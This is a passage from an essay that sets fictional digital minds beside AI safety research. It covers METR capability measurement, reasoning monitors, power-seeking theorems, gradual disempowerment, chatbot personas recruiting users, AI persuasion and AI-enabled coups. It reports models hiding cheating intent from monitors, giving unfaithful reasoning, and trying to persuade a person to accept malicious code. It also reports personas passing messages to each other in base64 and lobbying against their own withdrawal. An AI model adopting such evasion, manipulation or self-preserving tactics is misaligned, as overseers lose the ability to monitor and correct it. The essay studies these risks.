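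METR is finding AI performance harder to measure because it is running out of tasks that are difficult for models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can't show the full extent of a model's ability once the model solves its hardest problems. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the uncertainty range for that score was 5 to 66 hours.

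New tasks are expensive because somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of having two people try each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours, which would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier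 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is about work that computers can't grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of supervising AI, so this evidence suggests that AI was improving faster at producing work than at helping people judge it. However, Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

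Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in a real job. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as a figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as one from inside Google. This is a good reason not to read 27 hours as 27 hours of an ordinary employee's work, which involves vague instructions and other people. It is less reassuring for a supervisor, because messy work is also harder to check.

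### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Daniel hopes the Phites will design their own next computer and then improve on it a thousand times over. AI companies have begun to use AI in a somewhat similar way, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out how much difference it makes.

METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

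According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace rising further over the next year. This weakens the objection that slow experiments will soon hold AI research back, though METR looked only one year ahead.

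The Phites gain a century in an hour, while Anthropic was gaining about two years in a year. People can still follow at Anthropic's pace if they have time to look, but they have more to look at. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, an estimate that some colleagues dispute. The same reviewers, reading at their old pace, would have got through an eighth of the new code.

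People outside the company can see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR's staff saw the evidence, but Anthropic withheld it from readers because of competition, not because it was too strange for people to understand.

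Even with the evidence, the two organizations disagreed over whether an alarm should have gone off. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Daniel's fusion alarm failed because nobody had foreseen what it needed to detect, whereas here people had chosen the right thing to watch but still couldn't be sure when it had happened.

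### What people can read in a model

Daniel's staff can see everything in a Phite's brain, but it doesn't help them. AI developers can similarly inspect every weight in a model and every number it computes without knowing what most of them mean. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what these numbers mean.

Lucien explains that the Phites' old language was easier because it had a simple structure and its words matched things the Phites were visibly doing. The new one is abstract, and people may have no equivalent for half its concepts. His linguists also made the job harder by studying a frozen world and trying to replace experiments with thought, whereas the Phites had experimented on one another. Daniel can restore and rewind Phites, so his staff could have run a few slowly, changed one thing and listened for the difference.

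Researchers can trace some of the steps an AI model takes to reach an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes several cases. When the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. They replaced it with the equivalent for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They also found that the model added two-digit numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done the sum, however, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

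Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A model handles such a prompt in about a second, roughly ten thousand times faster. Tools improve, but people who read a model's internals this way face a milder version of Daniel's problems with both speed and language.

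Written reasoning is much easier to follow. Many current models work through a problem in ordinary words before they answer, and some of the hostile goals in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment appeared in this reasoning. The Phites provide nothing like it once they abandon their old language. But a model's written reasoning may omit things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

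Developers can also lose readable reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could catch cheating by reading the first one's reasoning. When they penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but often stopped revealing that intention. They advised leaving the reasoning alone, even if that has drawbacks, so that people can keep learning from it.

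No person could read everything that millions of copies of a model write, so developers rely on other models to do it. Lucien's arrangement is similar, with improved Phites explaining things to unimproved ones whose language the software can read. It has a similar weakness, since even Primo, who is improved, has trouble following the specialists on the moon. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a monitoring model's accuracy in detecting bad behaviour depends on its strength relative to the agent it watches. A developer's best model is therefore the hardest one to monitor, unless the developer monitors it with another copy, which may have the same faults.

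On the whole, today's models are more like the Phites before they improved their brains. People can read much of what the models write and a little of what happens inside them. Egan's story is a reasonable warning about what developers would lose if models came to reason in a form of their own.

### The price of a pause

The stories leave out most of the ordinary work that developers can do when they aren't in a hurry, such as saving versions of a model during training, running the same tests on each one many times, and comparing it with earlier models and other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues could see o3 siding more with its grader only because OpenAI had kept four versions of the model. Daniel has similar powers, but he uses them mostly to get better Phites. He never tests the laboratory on a few Phites in a slow copy of Sapphire before giving it to all of them.

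Pausing a model is also simpler than pausing a world. A model computes nothing between requests, so no time passes for it. A developer can also hold back a new model until testing is finished.

Commercial pressure works against all of this. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, citing first that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. At the time, METR's staff were in his offices measuring how much his own company had sped up. He may still have been sincere. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead, which is why he addressed the whole industry.

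Faster progress makes that choice harder. Developers have most reason to stop and examine their models when the models are changing quickly, but that is also when stopping would put them furthest behind. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then during a six-month stop, rivals' models would progress to tasks about three times as long as before. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be less than twice as long.

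## Would such minds leave, take over or be welcome successors?

Of the four stories' populations, only the Thronglets seem to take over. The Neoterics shut themselves in with their maker, the Phites leave for a universe of their own, and the Lambertians bring down Elysium without believing that anyone lives there. Threat models for real AI usually end in takeover or slow displacement. The stories differ largely because Sturgeon and Egan give their creatures somewhere to go.

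### Why almost any aim might favour power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, whatever their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that wants only to play chess.

A chess-playing robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. More computers and energy would let it play more or better, so it has a reason to take them, and nothing in its goal makes it care who loses them. It also has a reason to protect that goal, because a future version that preferred some other game would play less chess. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold such a system for long, since it would treat each one as another problem to solve.

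In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of this idea, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that minds with very different final aims would tend to seek the same means, including survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The Phites fit this description quite well. They improve their brains, learn physics and gain control of a laboratory because they want children.

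Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved part of this mathematically. In a simplified version of their example, an agent faces three one-way doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, the left door to a room with two places to stay, and the right door to a room with three. The agent can move freely within a room and cares only about the reward at the place where it settles.

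There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to the six places. In the last column of the table, each place's reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1.

| Door | Places to stay | Orders that make this door the best choice | Average of the best reward behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Left | 2 | 240 | 0.67 |
| Right | 3 | 360 | 0.75 |

Five out of six orders give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, though none mentions survival. The last column is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, which is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible aims.

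The proof works by swapping rewards. In any order that makes shutdown the best choice, the highest reward is at the shutdown door. Swapping it with the reward at one particular place in the right-hand room makes the right door best instead. So every order that favours shutdown has a partner that favours the right door. The orders that put the highest reward at either of the room's other two places also favour the right door, so more orders favour it than favour shutdown.

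The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can continue the game in thousands of ways, so most possible scoring rules favour staying alive, even rules quite unlike the game's own.

Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that always choose the best action in a world with a finite number of states. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends them to many other ways of making decisions. But in the first paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why an agent seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

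### What the critics say

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. A superintelligent agent whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an empire first.

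Gallow tests Bostrom's claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. In a single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse. But Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that open up more choices later and, in many decisions, that keep her desires as they are.

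The bias towards later choices is different from a desire to stay alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random and she commits to a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

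Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

Other critics question earlier steps in the argument. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that such claims need an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals, which would remove one of the tendencies that Omohundro and Gallow both accept.

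David Thorstad, also a philosopher, criticised the mathematical results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and took the criticism further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it, not just agents that find power useful or sometimes seek it.

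He then uses the theorem's own reasoning to challenge it by adding "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the example with three doors, a fourth door to a Dreamland with 100 states would be the best choice in 100 out of 106 cases, or about 94 per cent.

If defenders of the theorem accept that real agents would go to Dreamland, people can make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it. If they reply that a clever agent would see 100 ways of counting sheep as little better than one, they have given up counting states as a guide to what agents will do, so they can't use the count to show that agents will avoid shutdown.

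Thorstad's other objection seems to me the more damaging in its implications for forecasting.

Counting possible rewards reveals little about an AI system, because nobody draws its aims at random. Similarly, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have that preference just because many worse ones are conceivable. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think this may be hard to do.

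But training can also favour aims that nobody intended, as when later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. Thorstad thinks drastic misalignment is unlikely in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is weak evidence, because the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained also behaved well in conversation but misbehaved when working as an agent.

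In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's first paper, and thinks the original idea contains some truth. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result its death would have brought about, so survival rarely leaves it with fewer options. Tarsney also proves that agents with random aims are more likely than not to choose power, if power means a sufficiently wider range of possible results.

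However, he shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what such agents will choose. An agent that likes almost every outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes almost every outcome wants the power to bring about the few it loves. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is may be unable to predict its choice.

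The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent could gain enough power to bring about nearly anything. An agent with almost any aim would want such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world of many powerful rivals, a bid for power is risky, and the agent may lose things it wants, such as a quiet life. In Tarsney's reply, the danger therefore depends heavily on how far an AI system's abilities exceed everyone else's.

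### What makes leaving cheap

Thorstad's Dreamland closely resembles the place where the Phites end up. It is large and closed, and nothing that happens inside it does harm outside. Thorstad invented it to test a theorem, but it also shows why seeking options needn't mean seeking power over people, since a mind that finds more of what it wants in a separate world has a reason to go there.

The Phites' universe and the Neoterics' shield both remove the usual causes of conflict, so neither population has anything more to gain by fighting the people outside. The Phites have no neighbours who want the same matter and energy, and Daniel can no longer stop their computers. Everyone under the shield is self-sufficient and safe from attack.

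Both departures do some harm to people outside, but only at the moment of leaving. After that, the two sides need nothing from each other.

Two digital populations can conflict even when they have plenty of room, as in *Permutation City*. Elysium makes new processors without limit, so its people and the Lambertians never compete for computing power. But a single set of laws has to govern both worlds, and the Lambertians' laws replace Elysium's.

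The Thronglets have no world of their own to go to, and the power and memory they keep asking for can come only from the human world. It makes sense that, of the four stories, only theirs appears to end in takeover, though four invented plots can't show how often minds with nowhere else to go would choose to take over.

### If they had to share our world

Today's AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and people own all of it. A mind with modest wants could live on a small part of these resources, but even an ordinary want, such as the Phites' wish for children, can grow.

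Suppose the Phites had stayed and were free to have children, and their population doubled every hundred years of their own time, which is growth of about 0.7 per cent a year. A Phite century takes only about 53 minutes outside, so the population would double 27 times in a day, to about 130 million times its original size. If the first computer used one megawatt, by the next day the Phites would need around 130 terawatts, roughly seven times as much power as humanity uses.

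Such minds would have to limit births, think more slowly or take resources from people, and none of this requires them to dislike anyone. Daniel's ban on births was cruel, but it addressed a real problem that his creatures would have faced even without him.

Under known physics, the closest digital minds could come to leaving is moving into space. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so most of the energy in the solar system is elsewhere. But to use it, they would first need factories, rockets and time. Journeys would take years, which would seem far longer to minds that think much faster than people, and people could use the delay to stop them or build rivals.

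A mind that wanted as many resources as possible also wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space, because it could use Earth's resources to reach the rest. Leaving peacefully is therefore most plausible for minds that want limited resources, can get them elsewhere sooner than they could take them here, and don't expect to be pursued. The Phites meet these conditions because Egan lets them make a universe in an afternoon.

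Sharing a world needn't lead to conflict. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza and nobody loses by it. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Gallow adds that people might be useful to a superintelligence as well as a threat to it, and that a future without them might offer it fewer choices. Enforceable contracts like those Salib and Goldstein propose would be one way to make cooperation more worthwhile than fighting.

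### Losing influence without a fight

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever sought power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought matters more. If AI can replace that work and thought, the systems may drift away from what people want.

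People earn money mainly by working and spend it on things they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies grow coffee and ship it around the world because people with wages will pay for it.

Several pressures could weaken that link:

- Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to companies that let AI decide faster.
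- A new worker takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power.
- Employers must obey laws on wages and safety and pay social contributions for people, but have few such duties for AI.
- Students and employers who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes people less able to compete.

The loss might be hard to notice at first. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. People might also stay rich through investments or government payments while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

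Culture has similarly depended on people to remember and pass on songs, customs and ideologies, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create and share ideas, a belief could spread among them while harming people.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and all this text became available for training later models. Unrelated models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the personality spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

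AI could also speed up cultural change. A company can use it to test huge numbers of messages and find the ones people find hardest to resist, and societies may have less time to learn which ones to distrust. Many people may welcome AI companions that offer more patience and affection than anyone they know, so no one would have to force such changes on them.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. That need gave even harsh rulers some reason to educate their subjects and win their cooperation, and it helped push many states towards wider political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. AI could also give the state more influence over what citizens believed and did.

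Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies could spend their profits from AI on influencing politicians and public opinion, win more favourable rules, and grow richer still. This could weaken the obvious remedy of using one social system to correct another, for example by voting for taxes that share out those profits. Making each AI system follow its owner's intentions wouldn't be enough, because the owners would be under pressure to hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

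None of the four stories contains this process. "Microcosmic God" comes closest, since Conant's planes depend on power from the island, but that dependence develops in a few days through one man's scheme. Daniel's Phites and Cameron's Thronglets play almost no part in ordinary life before the end, so society never has a chance to rely on them.

Guarding a laboratory wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work of preventing it would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are still met.

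*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lost their jobs would keep their votes for some time and might tax AI heavily or slow its development. Kulveit and colleagues think this is possible, but they expect people's political influence to weaken along with their economic influence. On their account, people would have the best chance of changing course while companies and governments still needed them.

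### The case for welcoming successors

Some thinkers would accept AI taking humanity's place. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, inheriting its knowledge and culture instead of its genes. Like human children, they would eventually seek their own fortunes while humanity, their ageing parent, faded away. He also imagined that people could join them by having a machine copy their minds, a small part of the brain at a time.

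Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has made a related case in talks and interviews since 2023. He argues that no single authority controls what humanity does, and that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power. He concludes that AI succession is inevitable, and that people should prepare for it and could take pride in it.

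If artificial minds were conscious, curious and happy, it would be hard to justify denying them a future merely because they ran on chips. Thorstad mentions philosophers who doubt that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, partly because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. Human values will change anyway. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

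The last step in Sutton's argument is the weakest, because it assumes much of what Gallow and Thorstad dispute. Intelligent agents might not seek power, or people might limit how much power those agents could get. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good or give anyone a reason to speed it up.

Successors might also carry on little of what people value. Omohundro's robot could outlast humanity and fill the solar system with chess games that nobody enjoys. Moravec's comparison of successors to children makes this easy to overlook, because children have human brains and grow up among people. Today's language models inherit a great deal of human culture through their training, perhaps more directly than Moravec expected, but a model can describe friendship without valuing it.

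Another objection is that a few companies could make a decision affecting eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it. A defender can rightly reply that no generation agrees to the one that replaces it, but children usually let their parents live out their lives and keep a say in them. Lack of consent is therefore a much stronger objection to replacing people who are alive now than to a slow change in which everyone can live as they choose and have children if they wish.

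### The Thronglets as successors

The ending of "Plaything", which Brooker left deliberately ambiguous, somewhat complicates these arguments. If Cameron is right, the Thronglets join with people rather than replace them, and end human conflict. This is closer to Moravec's hope of joining the machines than to Omohundro's robot. Such a union could preserve memories, friendships and much else that people care about.

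The signal might also end conflict by leaving no one able to disagree. The friends in Tarsney's example can all have complete power because each is willing to give way. If the signal makes everyone equally willing, the Thronglets no longer have rivals only because they have changed what their rivals want. Lewis Gribben's reading of the ending as a kind of dictatorship would then be right, even if everyone felt content.

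Asking people afterwards wouldn't settle the question. Even if everyone said they were glad to have merged, they might be glad because life was better or because the signal had made them glad, and their answers would be the same either way. The only useful answers are those people give beforehand, when the signal hasn't yet affected their judgement.

Cameron is the only person known to have agreed, and he did so after devoting decades to the Thronglets and taking a lot of LSD.

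As far as Cameron explains the plan, the Thronglets' signal goes to everyone at once, and nobody who receives it can refuse the merger. The Thronglets could have offered the merger to volunteers first and let everyone else see how the volunteers fared before deciding. That would have kept whatever is good about the merger and answered most of the objection about consent.

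## Would people help them?

The Thronglets could never have sent their signal without Cameron, who loved them and supplied everything they needed. The Neoterics also owe their position to a person, Kidder, who gives the order that puts them behind the shield. He owns them and they follow the commands he types, but he isn't devoted to them.

Both men are human allies, people who give created minds resources, protection or access to the outside world. A keeper like Cameron does what the minds want and can supply what they lack, such as a person a police officer will talk to. An owner like Kidder directs the minds himself, and he can endanger other people even if the minds have no aims of their own.

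### People who act for a chatbot

No one is known to have gone as far for a chatbot as Cameron does for the Thronglets, but some people have gone further than the chatbots' makers expected.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown fond of. Some mourned it as they would a friend or a lover. Others campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. Adele Lopez's article for CivAI, *Parasitic AI* (2026), reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking him to restore it, and found this "a bit hair raising". OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

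This could happen without anyone being recruited. Customers complain when a company removes something they like, and people who already wrote with GPT-4o would naturally use it to write their complaints. But the episode matters for control because withdrawing a bad model is the simplest remedy, and here a company reversed a withdrawal within days because users were attached to the model. Enough opposition from users can keep a model in service even if the model does nothing to resist being shut down.

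For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found people posting on behalf of personas that had appeared in their chats. These personas claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals. She found almost no cases from before January 2025. The number rose sharply around the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

A typical case began when a user announced that their AI had awakened. The user's earlier interests then faded from the account, and the chatbot soon wrote most of the posts. Some users pasted messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on. Lopez decoded it and found rules against violence and a schedule for posting on social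 media.

Lopez later estimated that the user took on a project in about 30 per cent of cases. Many of these projects helped personas to spread or survive. "Seeds" were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on a newer model, they worked about half the time. "Spores" described a specific persona in enough detail for another model to take it up. Other users campaigned for AI rights, or published manifestos they hoped would end up in the training data of future models.

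Lopez thought the strongest predictors were using psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, having a mental illness or brain injury, and being interested in mysticism. Cameron, who takes LSD to hear what the Thronglets want, fits her list well.

In June 2025, the *New York Times* reported the closest real case to Cameron's violence. A man in Florida with a history of serious mental illness had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a persona he loved. He threatened revenge on the company's executives, and police shot him dead when he ran at them with a knife.

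### Recruitment without a recruiter

Lopez calls the harmful cases parasitic, but she points out that a parasite needn't intend anything. Selection could be enough to produce them. Seeds vary, they tend to produce personas like the ones they came from, and people copy some more than others, which meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. A persona that asks its user to post about it will appear on more screens than one that doesn't.

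People have so many conversations with chatbots that rare accidents are likely. Lopez estimates, from ChatGPT's 190 million daily users, that people started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April and early August 2025. If one in a million of those chats had produced a persona that its user was willing to work for, there would have been about 15,800 such personas.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One plausible prediction is a limit on harm. A persona that causes its user to lose their job and friends may also lose the account it spreads from, so the personas that last should be ones people can live with for years.

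A commenter under Lopez's article objected that the word "parasite" ignores what these people believed. The commenter argued that someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble inside a chat window will post strange messages for it out of kindness, much as Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true. Lopez agreed that the users mostly had good motives, such as altruism and curiosity, though she thought the personas also gave them an inflated sense of importance. She replied that an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too, and the fungus would still be a parasite.

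The commenter's account explains Cameron better. It is also more worrying, because it requires only a belief that a mind is suffering, not drugs, illness or flattery, and nobody has a reliable test for whether that belief is true. Even Lopez, who thinks most of these personas do harm, archives the ones users send her and hopes to run them in a community of their own if she can get funding.

She chose cases by hand from public posts and had no comparison group, so she can't show how common the behaviour was or how much of it the chatbots caused. About half the accounts she tracked stopped posting this kind of material after August 2025. Some users recovered when their chatbot told too blatant a lie, and one recovered after a newer Claude model challenged the persona's claims. The users had mostly given time and words, which is far less help than access to a state computer.

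### When an AI argues its case

An AI system seeking an ally might not wait for someone to grow fond of it. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that such a system could persuade people to act for it before it could do much on its own.

Current models are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with several kinds of people, including professionals. In three of their experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal, compared with volunteers who had chatted about something neutral.

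| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place.

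Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they lost their advantage over the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and people could hardly tell them apart.

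In a fourth experiment, each volunteer could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p. This comes closer to recruitment because people gave up their own money. But giving a few pence to a famous charity is very different from people giving an AI system their passwords.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An ally like Cameron has to stay convinced for decades or, as Cameron does, keep talking to the minds he serves.

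Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something more like a secret campaign. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

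Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone engage with its arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 it costs by traditional methods, but not dramatically so. Tadepalli looked for real-world effects to match the experiments and found no evidence of them.

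This is fairly reassuring about elections, but less so about whether digital populations could win human allies, because devoted users already give their chatbots ample attention. The people in Lopez's cases chose to talk to their personas. A persona's supposed suffering is also likely to come up in such conversations much more often than economic policy.

An AI may not need to hide what it is to persuade people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion with an AI, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they didn't expect to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more.

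Average effects are also a poor guide to recruitment. Many small changes of opinion can decide an election, but the Thronglets needed only one man to devote his life to them. Suppose one user in 10,000 could be converted as Cameron was. Even if all 3,160 people in the eight-week experiment had used the covert chatbot, there would be only about a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³¹⁶⁰) that they included such a person, and one conversion would hardly have changed the average. Among 190 million daily users, there would be 19,000 such people.

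These studies therefore can't rule out recruitment, and Lopez's cases can't show that any AI system set out to recruit someone for a purpose. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that comes nearer to showing this. In one of the UK institute's own security tests, a model tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A system that needs only one favour may be able to get it by deceiving someone, without gaining an ally.

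### Minds that obey one person

Kidder's creatures don't have to persuade him of anything. While he is alive and directing them, they aren't out of control by the strict definition in Bengio's survey. They would still be dangerous to anyone he decided to use them against.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. In their threat model, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Davidson discussed the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

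Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their consent.

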